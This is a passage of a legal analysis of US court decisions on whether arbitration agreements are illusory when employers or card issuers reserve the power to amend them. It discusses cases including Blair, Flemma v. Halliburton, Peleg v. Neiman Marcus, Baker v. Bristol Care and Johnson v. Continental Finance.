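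The change in *Hoover* added arbitration instead of removing it, and clicking a button under a warning about arbitration is clearer evidence of agreement than turning up for work. But the two plaintiffs could no longer pursue in court claims they had already filed there. Requiring acceptance therefore does not make changes prospective-only, because claimants can accept new terms that cover past claims.

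The plaintiffs in *Hoover* also relied on a federal rule that lets judges control how class actions are run. Some judges have used this rule to refuse to enforce agreements obtained by misleading or unfair conduct. Mehalchick found no such conduct. The company had included arbitration in its terms since 2021 and showed the new screen to every user who had not yet accepted the current version. The law firm Dechert describes a 2026 case against Equifax in which Judge Murphy took a stricter view of arbitration terms added after a lawsuit had begun. This protection depends on the company's conduct during a class action, so it would not help an employee with an unfiled individual claim.

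### Whether staying is a real choice

The case for treating continued work as consent starts with at-will employment, where an employer can usually change an employee's future pay or duties and leave her to decide whether to stay. It isn't obvious why arbitration should be different. Assent in contract law also depends on what people do rather than on their private reluctance. Judge McLaughlin (2026) repeated in *Levin v. Prime Communications Inc*, a June decision of a Pennsylvania appeals court, that someone can assent to an arbitration agreement by "any action" that shows it. And an employer with a clause like Scott's has to show its staff the new terms, so anyone who objects strongly enough can leave with the old terms intact.

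Few employees would give up a salary to keep the right to arbitrate over $400 of missing pay. The employer knows this and can count on nearly everyone accepting whatever terms it issues. For people who stay, acceptance therefore adds almost no protection beyond notice, and Scott's clause did not even require the notice to come in advance.

Some judges have considered this pressure under a different doctrine. In *Ferenchick v. Business Wire, Inc*, Hodge (2024), a judge in the federal district where Blair had sued, considered an arbitration agreement that an employer had required an account manager to sign after four years in the job. Hodge found that the take-it-or-leave-it demand, at such an unusual time, showed "oppression or surprise". Blair was also well into her job when her handbook arrived, having been at Scott for three years.

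Hodge also found that arbitration would be prohibitively expensive for Lawrence Ferenchick, who would have had to pay half the arbitrator's fees and, if he lost, the company's legal costs. She therefore held the agreement unconscionable and refused to enforce it. The contract specified California law. *Ferenchick* does not contradict *Blair*, but together the two cases make it hard to regard resignation as an ordinary way of declining an amendment.

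An employer can easily let employees reject amended terms and keep their jobs. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *Employers May Compel Arbitration Even Where Employee Failed to Sign Arbitration Agreement* (2019) describes a case in which Suzanne Hoffman, a former employee of FC Compassus, had never signed or returned its arbitration policy. Employees had 14 days to opt out, after which the policy bound both them and the company. Hoffman had not opted out, and the judge held her to the policy. That opt-out applied when employees first received the policy, but an employer could offer the same for amendments.

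The critics are right that current employees get little protection when they must either accept a change or resign. This is weaker as an objection to the holding in *Blair*, because Scott's promise only had to commit it to something. The judges read the promise as binding Scott, at least towards people who had left. But a court that thought the committee could change the handbook without anyone's acceptance would find no such commitment, and should call the promise illusory.

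### Crump's extra condition and the later cases

In *Crump v. MetaSource Acquisitions* (2019), another federal judge in eastern Pennsylvania held that *Blair* could not save an agreement that let the employer make changes without notice. The employer had the same "unfettered right" over the agreement's existence and scope that the Tenth Circuit had objected to in *Dumais*.

*Crump* also contained a test for trial courts applying *Blair*, which Judge Bissoon (2020), in *Mason v. Lowe's Companies, Inc*, quoted the following year. Under it, an arbitration agreement is not illusory where:

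- the employer can make changes only in writing;
- it must give employees notice of them;
- employees can accept by continuing to work;
- the changes take effect only prospectively.

The first three conditions come more or less from Scott's clause, but the fourth does not. Nothing in that clause limited changes to future events, and neither Newcomer nor Sloviter discussed the point. Conditions were added to *Halliburton* in much the same way.

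The addition is sensible because it protects the employee who stays. If a change on 1 April can apply only to later events, she can accept it and still arbitrate over her March pay. Under the wording, a clause that meets all four conditions is safe, but it is unclear whether one that meets only three would be. MetaSource had not promised notice, so the case did not depend on the fourth condition. *Blair*, as the appeals court's decision, still binds trial judges in Pennsylvania on clauses like Scott's.

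*Mason* did not settle the matter either. Michelle Mason had clicked "Agree" on an arbitration agreement with Lowe's and relied on *Crump* to try to avoid it. Bissoon replied that Lowe's, unlike MetaSource, had not reserved a right to change the agreement alone. She followed *Blair* on the simpler point that two promises to arbitrate are consideration for each other. When she rejected an argument about unfair pressure, she also noted that other employees had refused to sign and still worked at Lowe's.

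More recently, courts have cited *Blair* for more basic points or have decided whether the employee agreed to arbitrate at all. In *McMasters v. Restaurant Brands* (November 2025), which does not bind later panels, the Third Circuit cited *Blair* for the rule that both parties must show an intention to be bound.

In *Levin*, the parties disputed whether an employee had accepted an arbitration agreement electronically, and the appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had refused to consider the employer's evidence. The acknowledgement that the employer said he had clicked did not let the company amend the agreement by handing out a copy of the new terms. Any change needed a written agreement signed by both the employee and the company's vice-president of human resources, so the employee could have kept working after a proposed change without accepting it.

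## Flemma v. Halliburton, Peleg and Baker: notice that did not protect past events

The clause in *Blair* best protected people who had left the company, because they could no longer accept new terms by staying. Edward Flemma was much worse off under Halliburton's dispute resolution programme, because the company could amend it without anyone's acceptance and promised notice only to current employees. In 2013 New Mexico's Supreme Court refused to enforce the programme, although the Texas Supreme Court had upheld it in 2002 on different wording. At about the same time, courts in California and Missouri refused to enforce other companies' arbitration agreements, even though those employers had promised 30 days' notice of any change.

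### Halliburton's narrower terms

As Justice Vigil (2013) recounts in *Flemma v. Halliburton Energy Services, Inc.*, Halliburton hired Flemma in Louisiana in 1982 and promoted him several times over the next twenty-six years. By 2006 he was district manager in Farmington, New Mexico, where the company planned to merge three facilities into one. It preferred a site inside the city limits, partly for the tax incentives, but Flemma thought that site would endanger the public. By his account, he kept saying so after his supervisor told him to keep quiet if he valued his career. Halliburton dismissed him in April 2008. He refused an offer of twelve weeks' pay to resign and give up his claims, and in December he sued for retaliatory discharge.

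Halliburton asked the judge to send the case to arbitration. It had mailed Flemma the programme four times between December 1997 and October 2001, each time stating that anyone who kept working agreed to it. Flemma did not remember seeing the mailings and suggested that his ex-wife might have thrown them away.

The October 2001 text let Halliburton amend the programme "at any time by giving at least 10 days notice to current Employees". It then provided that "no amendment shall apply to a Dispute for which a proceeding has been initiated". The termination term had the same two parts. These terms differ from the ones the Texas court quoted in *In re Halliburton*:

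| | Terms quoted in Texas in 2002 | Terms mailed to Flemma in October 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an amendment | None in the quoted term | 10 days, to current employees |
| Claims an amendment could not affect | Known claims | Filed claims |
| Notice of termination | 10 days | 10 days, to current employees |
| Claims termination could not affect | Accrued claims | Filed claims |

The version sent to Flemma added advance notice of amendments, which the Texas version seems to have lacked. In every other respect it protected employees less. Unlike the Texas version, it let amendments apply to a worker who had complained to the company but not yet started an arbitration.

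It is unclear when or why the wording changed. Halliburton told the New Mexico courts that its four mailings were "essentially identical". If that was true of these terms, the narrower version dates back to December 1997, about a month after the company first told James Myers, the Texas foreman, about the programme. Two versions would then have existed at the same time. Much the same wording appears in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, a case involving another Halliburton company that a Texas court of appeals decided a month before the Texas Supreme Court decided *Halliburton*. Mallano (2012) discusses the earlier case in *Peleg v. Neiman Marcus Group, Inc*. Vigil's opinion does not cite the Texas Supreme Court's ruling or explain the difference.

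If Halliburton did replace the more generous terms, it used its amendment power to loosen the limits on that power. The terms the Texas court quoted would not have prevented this, at least for disputes the company had not yet heard about.

### Valid in Texas, unenforceable in New Mexico

New Mexico courts normally apply the law of the place where the parties made the contract. Halliburton had invited its employees to accept by working, and Flemma was working in Texas when the last mailing went out. New Mexico's Court of Appeals therefore applied Texas law and held, over a dissent, that he had to arbitrate. The court thought the two states differed only over the evidence needed to prove that an employee had agreed.

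Vigil, writing for all five justices, accepted that Texas law would recognise the agreement. But a New Mexico court can decline to apply another state's law when the result would offend New Mexico's public policy. She held that enforcing this agreement would do so because it was unconscionable, as Halliburton could "change the rules of the game just before it starts".

Eight months passed between Flemma's dismissal and his lawsuit. In that time Halliburton could have made arbitration more restrictive, given its current employees ten days' notice, and applied the new terms to him. He would have found out only when he tried to bring his claim. Vigil pointed out that dismissed employees, the people most likely to use such a programme, would not get the notice. She did not suggest that Halliburton had done this, but, as in *Dumais*, the power to do it was enough to make the promise illusory.

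After setting Texas law aside, Vigil held that the parties had made no agreement under New Mexico law. Halliburton could amend or abolish the programme after a claim accrued, so its promise to arbitrate was illusory and Flemma had received no consideration for his own promise.

Halliburton had a reasonable answer to each step. New Mexico also has a strong policy of letting people make their own contracts, and under its precedents a judge may reject another state's law only for an interest that is "fundamental and separate from general policies of contract interpretation". How much power a company may reserve looks like an ordinary question of contract law on which states can differ. Vigil replied that unconscionability is a principle of public policy. She relied on two cases in which her court had refused to enforce loan agreements that forced borrowers into arbitration but let lenders sue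 over the claims they were most likely to have. The comparison is loose because, as she acknowledged, Halliburton's programme sent both sides' claims to arbitration.

On the second step, Halliburton argued that each side's promise to arbitrate was consideration. Vigil quoted the opening words of section 77 of the Restatement but stopped before the exception for a promisor who may lose the choice before making it. If Flemma had filed for arbitration in the week after his dismissal, and Halliburton had not already announced a change, Halliburton could not have changed the terms in time and would have had to arbitrate.

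So Halliburton had made a limited promise. The finding that the clause was unfair to dismissed employees is easier to defend than the finding that the company had promised nothing.

### Where New Mexico draws the line

Vigil agreed with the trial judge that the case fell between two earlier ones, both involving Citadel, a radio company. In *Salazar v. Citadel* (2004), Citadel could amend or end its arbitration policy at any time without restriction, and New Mexico's Supreme Court refused to enforce it. In *Sisneros v. Citadel Broad. Co* (2006), the policy exempted "claims which accrued before the amendment or termination" from any change, and the New Mexico Court of Appeals held that Citadel's promise was binding. A claim over a dismissal accrues on the day of the dismissal, so from that day Citadel had to arbitrate under the terms then in force, however long the employee took to file, whereas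 Halliburton's clause protected the employee only from the day of filing.

In *Sisneros*, Citadel's policy promised to tell employees about changes, but it set no waiting period, and a change would take effect even for an employee who never received notice. The exemption for accrued claims was therefore enough to keep the promise binding, though the notice term gave employees hardly any protection. The Texas majority in *Henry & Sons*, which required both limits, would have rejected that clause.

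In *Counce v. DreamSpring* (2022), Chief Judge Hanisee considered a clause that protected "pending" claims. DreamSpring, the employer, argued that "pending" meant "not yet initiated or begun", which would have extended the protection to people who had not filed. Hanisee replied that New Mexico courts had consistently used the word for matters somebody had already started.

DreamSpring also argued that the clause stopped it from making changes once it had notice of a claim, whether or not the employee had filed. Hanisee was willing to assume this but still held the promise illusory, because a claim accrues before the employer hears about it and DreamSpring could amend the agreement in between. On that reasoning, protecting known claims is not enough in New Mexico, and the amendment term that kept Halliburton's promise binding in Texas would fail there. *Counce* is unpublished, so it carries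 less weight than *Flemma*, but it follows from *Flemma*'s decision to draw the line at accrual. The New Mexico Court of Appeals (2023) cited *Flemma* and *Salazar* together a year later when it upheld another refusal to compel arbitration.

Protecting more than known claims makes some sense, because an employer can often foresee claims. For instance, an employer that has just dismissed a group of workers could change the terms before any of them complained.

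Hanisee also separated unconscionability from lack of consideration, which *Flemma* had used together. Unconscionability is a reason not to enforce a contract that exists, while a lack of consideration means that the parties never made one. Hanisee found no contract, so he did not need to decide whether the terms were fair. Vigil needed both ideas in *Flemma* because unconscionability allowed her to decline to apply Texas law, and lack of consideration decided the case under New Mexico law.

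Halliburton's programme named the Federal Arbitration Act, rather than any state's law, as its governing law. A clause choosing Texas law might have helped the company. Courts usually respect such clauses but sometimes set them aside, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Arbitration Clauses, State Law and Choice of Law*. In *Peleg*, a California court respected the employer's choice of Texas law, and the employer lost because of that choice.

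### A month's warning at Neiman Marcus

Amir Peleg sold fragrances at the Neiman Marcus store in Beverly Hills until the company dismissed him in February 2008. He alleged that the company had discriminated against him over his national origin, religion and sexual orientation, and had falsely accused him of stealing samples. When he sued that October, Neiman Marcus produced its arbitration agreement, which bound both sides. The company could amend or revoke the agreement in writing on 30 days' advance notice, but a change would not affect a claim "filed for arbitration prior to the effective date".

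The trial judge sent Peleg to arbitration in 2009. His lawyer appeared at the hearing in October 2010 but said she had no authority to represent him there, so the arbitrator dismissed the case and ordered him to pay Neiman Marcus $40,350.22 in legal costs. Peleg appealed, and two of the three appeal judges agreed with his original argument that the agreement was illusory. The case went back to court four years after he was fired, and the arbitration no longer counted.

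Mallano, writing for the majority, first considered the notice provision, which in his view "merely indicates when a contract change will take effect". The company still decides what the change will be and which claims it covers. Thirty days is also very little time to prepare a claim for arbitration, and few employees would want to file so soon when the law usually allows them much longer.

An employee who receives a warning often would not file within the 30 days, even though filing could protect her. One of Mallano's two hypothetical cases explains why. An employee takes a sexual harassment complaint to the personnel department, as companies encourage employees to do. Neiman Marcus investigates, concludes that she may have a good claim, and announces that harassment claims in California will now go to three arbitrators, with a right of appeal to a court. The two sides seem close to a settlement,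 so she doesn't file. The talks fail after the 30 days run out, and she has to arbitrate under terms the company wrote with her case in mind.

In Mallano's other example, Neiman Marcus closes some stores and lays off staff, and soon afterwards a federal appeals court issues a decision that favours employers. The company shortens the notice period from 30 days to ten and then ends the arbitration agreement in that state. Employees who sue after the ten days have passed end up in a federal court bound by the new decision. The shortened notice period deserves more attention than Mallano gave it, because a company that can amend every term of an agreement can also amend the term that promises notice.

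Mallano accepted that filed claims were rightly exempt from changes, but held that the agreement "does not go far enough" because it left the company free to choose how to treat anyone with an unfiled claim. He wrote that, to avoid being illusory under Texas law, an agreement must exempt every claim that has accrued or that the employer knows about.

### Whether Texas law required that much

Justice Rothschild dissented, arguing that Mallano had described what Texas law ought to be. Three decisions of the Texas Court of Appeals, *Kellogg Brown & Root* (2002), *Nabors Drilling* (2006) and *Champion Technologies* (2006), had upheld clauses of exactly this kind, which let the employer make changes on 10 or 30 days' notice and exempted only cases already under way. No Texas decision had rejected such a clause. The Texas Supreme Court had upheld Halliburton's more generous terms in 2002, but it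 had never said they were the minimum.

Mallano dismissed the three decisions as inconsistent with *Halliburton*. The first came before that ruling, and the second relied on the first. The third, *Champion Technologies*, was easier to dismiss because the court acknowledged that Halliburton's amendments had applied only to claims the company did not know about, but still upheld a clause whose amendments could reach known claims.

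Rothschild has the stronger argument under Texas law as it stood in 2012. A California court applying another state's law is supposed to apply it as that state's courts have interpreted it. *AdvancePCS* also supports her, because the Texas Supreme Court reasoned there that the company could not have avoided arbitration if the pharmacies had "invoked arbitration rather than filing suit". That comes close to treating the protection of filed claims as enough.

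Mallano's rule also requires more than *Halliburton* did. A claim the employer knows about has already accrued, so a duty to exempt claims that are "accrued or known" means exempting all accrued claims. Halliburton's amendment term did not exempt them all. Mallano also wrote at one point that Halliburton had to give ten days' notice of a modification, although Rothschild noticed that the quoted term did not require it.

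In *Flemma*, Vigil accepted in 2013 that Texas would recognise an agreement that protected only filed claims. A year earlier, Mallano had held that Texas would refuse to enforce such an agreement. Two appeal courts outside Texas therefore took opposite views of Texas law, and the employer lost in both. The New Mexico courts may not have looked closely at the point, because they had mostly examined Texas law on whether Flemma had agreed to the programme.

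Mallano's opinion is much stronger as a judgment about fairness. In his harassment example, a company amends its terms in response to one person's complaint, and thirty days' notice does little to prevent that.

### The limit California judges imply

Mallano also discussed how California law would treat an amendment clause, because he had to check that Texas law did not offend a fundamental California policy. Under California law, every contract includes a duty of good faith and fair dealing. In *24 Hour Fitness v. Superior Court* (1998), the judges rejected an employee's argument that her employer's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the employer could change the handbook "at any time for any reason without advance notice". They thought the company's duty to use this power fairly and in good faith was enough to make the promise binding. A California court took the same view in 2000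 in a case against Scott Specialty Gases, the employer in *Blair*.

Neither decision spelled out what good faith required. Mallano read the duty as barring the employer from applying a change to any accrued or known claim. So even when a clause doesn't mention past claims, the duty supplies a limit that keeps the promise binding. The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result under Texas law in *Carey*, another case in which 24 Hour Fitness was the employer. It read the clause's silence as permission to make retroactive changes.

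The implied duty cannot contradict the contract's express terms. If a clause plainly applies changes to accrued claims, California judges cannot read in an exemption, and the promise is illusory. Judges can therefore uphold the promise of a company that reserves the right to change anything at any time, but they may be unable to uphold the promise of a company that gives 30 days' notice and exempts filed claims, because its terms are too specific. The rule makes some sense, since judges can fill a gap in a contract more easily than they can override its words. But it rewards vague drafting, and an employee who reads a vague clause won't know that the law protects her.

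Neiman Marcus's agreement would probably have failed under California law too, unless another term saved it. The company could have argued that its clause exempted filed claims and was silent about the rest, leaving a gap that the limit implied by good faith could fill. But most readers would take a clause that exempts only filed claims to mean that changes apply to unfiled ones, and Mallano read it that way.

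Another term did help the employer in *Casas v. Carmax Auto Superstores* (California Court of Appeal, 2014). CarMax, a car dealer, could change its arbitration terms only on 31 December, after posting a notice at all its locations by 1 December. The trial judge thought the promise illusory, partly because employees had no assurance they would learn of a change. CarMax appealed.

Limiting amendments to one date each year gives employees time to file under the old terms. Neiman Marcus could respond to a complaint at any time by issuing new terms that took effect a month later. If an employee complained to CarMax in March, the company had to wait until the end of December to change its terms, so she had nine months to file under the old ones. That limit is a real commitment under section 77, even if some employees miss the date. Employees with grievances in December had much less protection.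 CarMax dismissed Mario Casas, a service consultant, on 17 December 2010. If it had posted new terms on 1 December, they would have taken effect two weeks after he left.

Casas pointed to a sentence in the rules that applied the terms in force when CarMax received the employee's arbitration request. Justice Johnson, who had joined Mallano's opinion in *Peleg*, agreed that if this sentence applied new terms to older claims, good faith could not override it and the contract would be illusory. But another rule provided that any rule in conflict with "a mandatory provision of applicable law" would change automatically to comply. Johnson concluded that CarMax could not apply a modification to a claim that had arisen earlier, and he sent Casas to arbitration.

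This solution is convenient for employers. The law on illusory promises only prevents a company that hasn't bound itself from enforcing the agreement. It doesn't require the company to exempt past claims, so calling that a mandatory provision is something of a stretch. The solution also lets a company print a rule it cannot enforce and correct it only when somebody sues. A former employee who reads the printed rule may give up on a claim without learning that a judge would have protected it. Still, once the court has read the rules this way, CarMax must arbitrate older claims on the older terms, and those who do sue get the protection that Mallano wanted.

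### Thirty days' notice and no exemption in Missouri

Notice was almost the only limit on the employer's right to amend in *Baker v. Bristol Care, Inc* (2014), decided by the Supreme Court of Missouri. Bristol Care ran long-term care homes and promoted Carla Baker from an hourly job to administrator of one of them. She received a salary and a rent-free home in the building, and signed an employment agreement and an arbitration agreement at the same time. After Bristol dismissed her, she brought a class action over unpaid overtime.

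Bristol had reserved the right to "amend, modify or revoke" the arbitration agreement on 30 days' prior written notice. The clause did not exempt any claims from such changes, even those already filed. Bristol argued that because it had to give notice beforehand, changes could apply only to later events.

Judge Teitelman, writing for four of the seven judges, rejected this because a company can give advance notice of a retroactive change. If an arbitration were going badly for Bristol, he reasoned, the company could announce that in 30 days it would no longer accept the result. Nothing in the clause would stop it, so its promise to arbitrate was illusory.

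The notice period in *Laclede* created a commitment, but such a commitment does little to help Bristol here, because few arbitrations would finish within 30 days and an arbitration that the company can then abandon may be worth nothing.

Bristol relied on a federal decision from Oklahoma, *Pierce v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2003), which had upheld a clause with only ten days' notice. Teitelman distinguished it because that clause also exempted disputes in which a proceeding had begun, and described it as limited to "prospective amendment". New Mexico had found almost the same words inadequate in *Flemma* fifteen months earlier. Missouri did not have to decide whether protecting filed claims is enough, because Bristol's clause did not protect even those. But Teitelman's remark suggests that a change can count as prospective in Missouri even if it takes arbitration away from someone whose claim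 has accrued but has not been filed.

Judge Wilson's dissent, which two colleagues joined, made the best case for the employer. He thought no court would let Bristol do what Teitelman imagined. If Bristol tried to escape an arbitration already in progress, judges would hold it to the narrower reading it was offering in this case, so the court should adopt that reading now. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that makes a contract enforceable to one that invalidates it.

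Wilson also objected to looking at the arbitration promises on their own. Baker had signed both documents to get the promotion, and in return Bristol had promised her a salary, a home and either five days' notice or five days' pay if it dismissed her without specified cause. One good promise can be consideration for several made in return, and judges do not ask whether the exchange was equal. On this view, Baker's promise to arbitrate had consideration even if Bristol's was empty.

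The majority answered that these benefits were part of a job Bristol could end at any time, and that continued at-will employment is not consideration in Missouri. This is the weakest part of its opinion. Five days' pay is a small commitment, but Bristol could not withhold it when the agreement required it. In a law journal note, Richard Byrd warned that the ruling might "quietly revolutionize Missouri law" on employment agreements. The majority was right that notice alone does not prevent retroactive changes, but it argued less convincingly that the whole exchange depended on that point.

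Bristol's agreement also contained a term asking a court to modify it if necessary to make it enforceable. Wilson would have used that term to bar changes to Baker's rights over any claim "after she has asserted it". The majority did not discuss the term, although a similar one had saved CarMax's agreement five months earlier. Wilson's modification would have protected Baker, who had already sued, but not a colleague who had worked the same unpaid overtime and had not yet complained.

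## Johnson v. Continental Finance and Canteen v. Charlotte Metro: changes to consumer accounts

Bristol Care had promised its employees 30 days' written notice of any change. Banks and card companies change the terms of many accounts at once, by post, email or putting a new document on a website. Some of them promise only the notice the law already requires. A customer can usually close an account more easily than an employee can leave a job, but she may never see the new terms.

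In 2024 the Supreme Court of North Carolina enforced an arbitration term that a credit union had added by email. The next year, a federal appeals court applying Maryland law refused to enforce a card company's arbitration agreement because the company could change it too freely. The credit union and the card company had used similar wording to reserve the power to change their terms.

### What Maryland requires of an amendment clause

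Maryland's rule comes from another employment case. Ronnie Cheek became a senior sales executive at United Healthcare, which made its arbitration policy a condition of the job. United could "alter, amend, modify, or revoke" the policy "at any time with or without notice". United eliminated his position about seven months after he started, and he sued for pay he said it owed him.

In *Cheek v. United Healthcare of the Mid-Atlantic, Inc.* (2003), Judge Battaglia held that United's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the clause seemed to let United revoke the policy after an arbitration had begun, or even after the arbitrator had ruled. United's lawyer told the court that United would not do this in Cheek's case, but that assurance could not change the written terms.

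Cheek's job could not supply the missing consideration, because a judge deciding whether to compel arbitration may ask only whether an arbitration agreement exists, and examining the employment contract could mean deciding the dispute over his pay. Battaglia added that if work already done counted as consideration, no arbitration promise attached to a job could fail, however empty it was. Alabama's Supreme Court had enforced the same United policy in 1998, by five votes to four, accepting the job as consideration.

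Judge Harrell dissented in *Cheek*. He agreed with Alabama about the job, and he would also have read United's power as applying only to later events, so United would have had to arbitrate every dispute under the terms in force when the events behind it happened. This would have protected accrued claims, but it is a generous reading of a clause that let United revoke the policy "at any time".

Three years later the same court enforced an agreement that Circuit City, an electronics retailer, could change without its employees' consent. La'Tia Holloman signed it when she applied for a job in 2001 and later sued for sex discrimination. Circuit City could change or end the agreement only on 31 December, after 30 days' written notice. It could give that notice by posting it at its stores by 1 December.

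The lower appeals court had relied on the notice requirement because it bound Circuit City for at least 30 days. Battaglia (2006), in *Holloman v. Circuit City Stores, Inc*, relied on the notice and the fixed date together, with two judges dissenting. Circuit City was bound for 364 days of the year, and an employee who learned of a coming change had 30 days to arbitrate under the old terms. *Holloman* therefore does not establish that notice alone is enough in Maryland.

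Circuit City's limits also did not protect every accrued claim. Its rules applied the terms in force when the company received the employee's arbitration request, even to claims that arose before a change. An employee harassed on 20 December who filed in January would have got the new terms. Battaglia quoted this rule without objecting to it, though a similar one later troubled the California court in *Casas*. Maryland seems to accept a limit on when a company can change its terms, even if the change then applies to past events.

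The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, North Carolina and three other states, followed *Cheek* in a 2022 case against a car dealer. Former employees alleged that fraudulent pay practices had reduced their commissions and final paychecks, according to Justia's *Michael Coady v. Nationwide Motor Sales Corp* (2022). The page that employees signed to acknowledge the handbook let the dealer change its policies. Maynard Nexsen's *Employers should be aware of shifts in how arbitration agreements can be* (2022) explains that the judges treated this page as part of the arbitration agreement, which made the agreement illusory. In Texas, The Boot Jack had avoided that result in *24R* because its power to amend was in a separate manual.

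### A promise to give the notice "required by law"

Continental Finance markets and services high-interest credit cards for people with poor credit. Tiffany Johnson and Tracy Crider, two Maryland cardholders, each filed a class action against it. They alleged that it lent without a licence at rates far above Maryland's legal limits, and that it passed the loans through a bank to use the bank's exemption from those limits. Continental asked the federal trial court to send both cases to arbitration.

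The cardholder agreements let Continental change any term "in our sole discretion, upon such notice to you as is required by law". Continental could also apply a change to a balance the customer already owed, as far as the law permitted.

The agreements specified Utah law for Johnson and Missouri law for Crider. In *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company*, Judge Wilkinson (2025) refused to apply either. If Continental's promises were illusory, there might be no contract, and he could not apply a term of the contract before deciding whether the contract existed. He instead used Maryland's ordinary rule, under which the governing law is that of the place where the last act needed to make the contract binding occurred. That led to Maryland law, because both women had accepted and used their cards there. In *Peleg*, by contrast, the California court used the employer's chosen Texas law to decide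 whether its promise was illusory.

Continental argued that its clause resembled Circuit City's because both required notice. Wilkinson replied that Continental had promised only what the law already required, and such a promise cannot be consideration. The clause also required only "notice", not prior notice, so Continental could change a term and tell customers afterwards.

Continental then proposed reading "required by law" as "required to make the contract enforceable by law", which, on its view of *Cheek* and *Holloman*, meant advance notice. A similar argument had succeeded for CarMax in California, but Wilkinson rejected Continental's because the clause did not say that and gave Continental "sole discretion". The proposed reading would also have made the amendment clause almost impossible to challenge, since a court could read into it any limit it found missing.

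His point about existing legal duties is more doubtful. Under a comment on section 77 of the Restatement, a limit imposed by law can keep a promise from being illusory. If a statute had required a month's notice before Continental changed its arbitration terms, Continental could not have changed them overnight to avoid an arbitration, even though its own clause added nothing to the statute.

The court had evidence, however, of what Continental considered adequate notice. In 2022 Continental removed a term that required it to advance arbitration filing fees. This made arbitration more expensive to start but did not abolish it. Continental notified customers by posting the new agreement on its website. The judges in *Dumais*, *Cheek* and *Flemma* had no such example before them.

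Wilkinson's opinion could be read to mean that Johnson and Crider never had a credit card contract. Judge Wynn joined the opinion but wrote separately to narrow this point. Maryland treats a promise to arbitrate as a separate agreement that needs its own consideration. The arbitration agreement failed because Continental's promise to arbitrate was illusory, but the exchange of card services for payment could still support the rest of the contract.

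Judge Niemeyer agreed that a judge should decide the question under Maryland law, but he thought Continental's promise was binding. In his view, a change bound customers only if Continental notified them and they kept using their cards. Anyone who objected could close the account with a telephone call. He distinguished *Cheek* because United could act without notice or consent. He accused the majority of striking down a lawful arrangement that card companies generally use to change their terms.

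This resembles the argument that succeeded in *Blair*, and it is stronger here because closing an account is rarely as great a hardship as resigning. But Continental could also change the right to close the account, as Wilkinson pointed out. Closing the account would also do little for a customer who owed money, since the debt would remain and Continental had reserved the option to apply changes to it. Niemeyer quoted the amendment clause without the sentence that gave Continental this option.

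The two judges also disagreed about *DIRECTV v. Mattingly*, a 2003 Maryland case. An earlier ruling in that dispute, *John A. Mattingly, Sr. v. Hughes Electronics Corporation, et al* (Adkins, 2002), describes how John Mattingly tried to bring a class action over a $2.81 late fee for satellite television. DIRECTV had added an arbitration clause about a month after he subscribed. Maryland's highest court later held that he was not bound by the clause because he had not received proper notice.

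Niemeyer took *DIRECTV* to show that a change needs both notice and assent, which would limit Continental's power. Wilkinson answered that DIRECTV's contract expressly required written notice describing the change and its effective date, and let customers cancel if they disagreed. He thought such detailed, advance notice constrained a company because customers could leave before the change took effect. He did not say that changes must also be prospective-only. His opinion therefore gives more weight to the advance notice that the Fifth Circuit required in *Nelson* than to the protection of past claims.

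On the same day, the same three Fourth Circuit judges decided a companion case, *Bailey v Mercury Fin* (2025). The majority refused to enforce another card contract's arbitration clause for the reasons given in *Johnson*, and Niemeyer again dissented. In May the three judges upheld a refusal to compel arbitration in *Ford v Genesis Fin Sols* (2025), relying "mostly" on *Johnson*. Their unsigned opinion in *Ford* is unpublished and does not bind later panels.

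Ward warns in *Amending Arbitration Clauses* that *Johnson* may create a similar risk for websites that change their terms without prior notice and treat continued use as acceptance. But the ruling concerns Maryland law, and Wilkinson stressed that other states could adopt or reject Maryland's approach.

### Arbitration by email in North Carolina

North Carolina had already taken a different approach. Pamela Phillips opened a checking account with Charlotte Metro Credit Union in 2014. The agreement let the credit union change its terms "[e]xcept as prohibited by applicable law" and promised to notify her of changes "as required by law". It had no arbitration clause, but it required that any legal action over the agreement be brought in the county where the credit union was located.

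In *Canteen v. Charlotte Metro Credit Union* (2022), before the Court of Appeals of North Carolina, Phillips alleged that the credit union had charged her unauthorised fees from 2018 to 2020. Someone else brought a class action over its overdraft fees in 2020. In January 2021 the credit union added a term that required arbitration of certain disputes and barred members from bringing class actions.

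Charlotte Metro emailed Phillips about the change on 5 January, 2 February and 2 March. The new term took effect on 1 February, and a letter linked in the January email gave members until 10 February to opt out. The second email therefore came after the term had taken effect, and the third came after the opt-out deadline. Phillips did not opt out, and on 25 March she brought her own class action. All the disputed fees came before the amendment, so her claim had accrued when the terms changed, but she had not yet filed it.

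Justice Berger (2024) held in *Canteen v. Charlotte Metro Credit Union* that Phillips had to arbitrate. Changing a contract normally requires both sides' agreement and new consideration, but he thought neither was necessary because Phillips had agreed in 2014 that the credit union could change the terms by giving notice.

The credit union still had to use this power in good faith. Berger drew the meaning of good faith from *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), in which a California court confined changes to the original agreement's "universe of terms", meaning subjects that the agreement addressed and that the parties could reasonably have anticipated changing. Bank of America could not add arbitration because its original contract did not deal with how or where to resolve disputes. Charlotte Metro's contract addressed this subject by specifying the county for lawsuits, and Berger treated arbitration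 as simply a change of forum.

He used the same limit to reject Phillips's argument that the credit union's power made the contract illusory. Good faith required changes to stay within the original subjects, and the contract itself excluded changes that the law prohibited. The credit union therefore did not have unlimited freedom over what it would do.

This limit restricts what the company can change but not when, so the company can still rewrite its dispute terms after a dispute has arisen. Berger borrowed the limit from California but did not adopt the protection for past claims that Mallano had drawn from the same duty in *Peleg*. That protection would have let Phillips stay in court.

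### The dissent's objections

Justice Riggs, joined by Justice Earls, argued that the majority's limit did not bind the credit union to arbitrate anything. The credit union could later exempt its own claims and leave Phillips's in arbitration, because such a change would still concern how to resolve disputes. She also thought good faith prevents a company from taking back opportunities it gave up when it signed the contract. She cited a draft of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts as support. She would have accepted a change with a savings clause that left past claims alone.

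Berger dismissed most of the cases she cited because they involved employment contracts that had provided for arbitration from the start. This distinction is somewhat persuasive, because those courts were often looking for consideration for the arbitration promise itself. Berger did not look for separate consideration because he treated arbitration as an amendment to an account agreement that Phillips conceded was valid. Maryland law, as Wynn explained, requires separate consideration. This difference helps explain why the two courts disagreed over such similar wording, but it does not answer Riggs's objection to applying the change to past fees.

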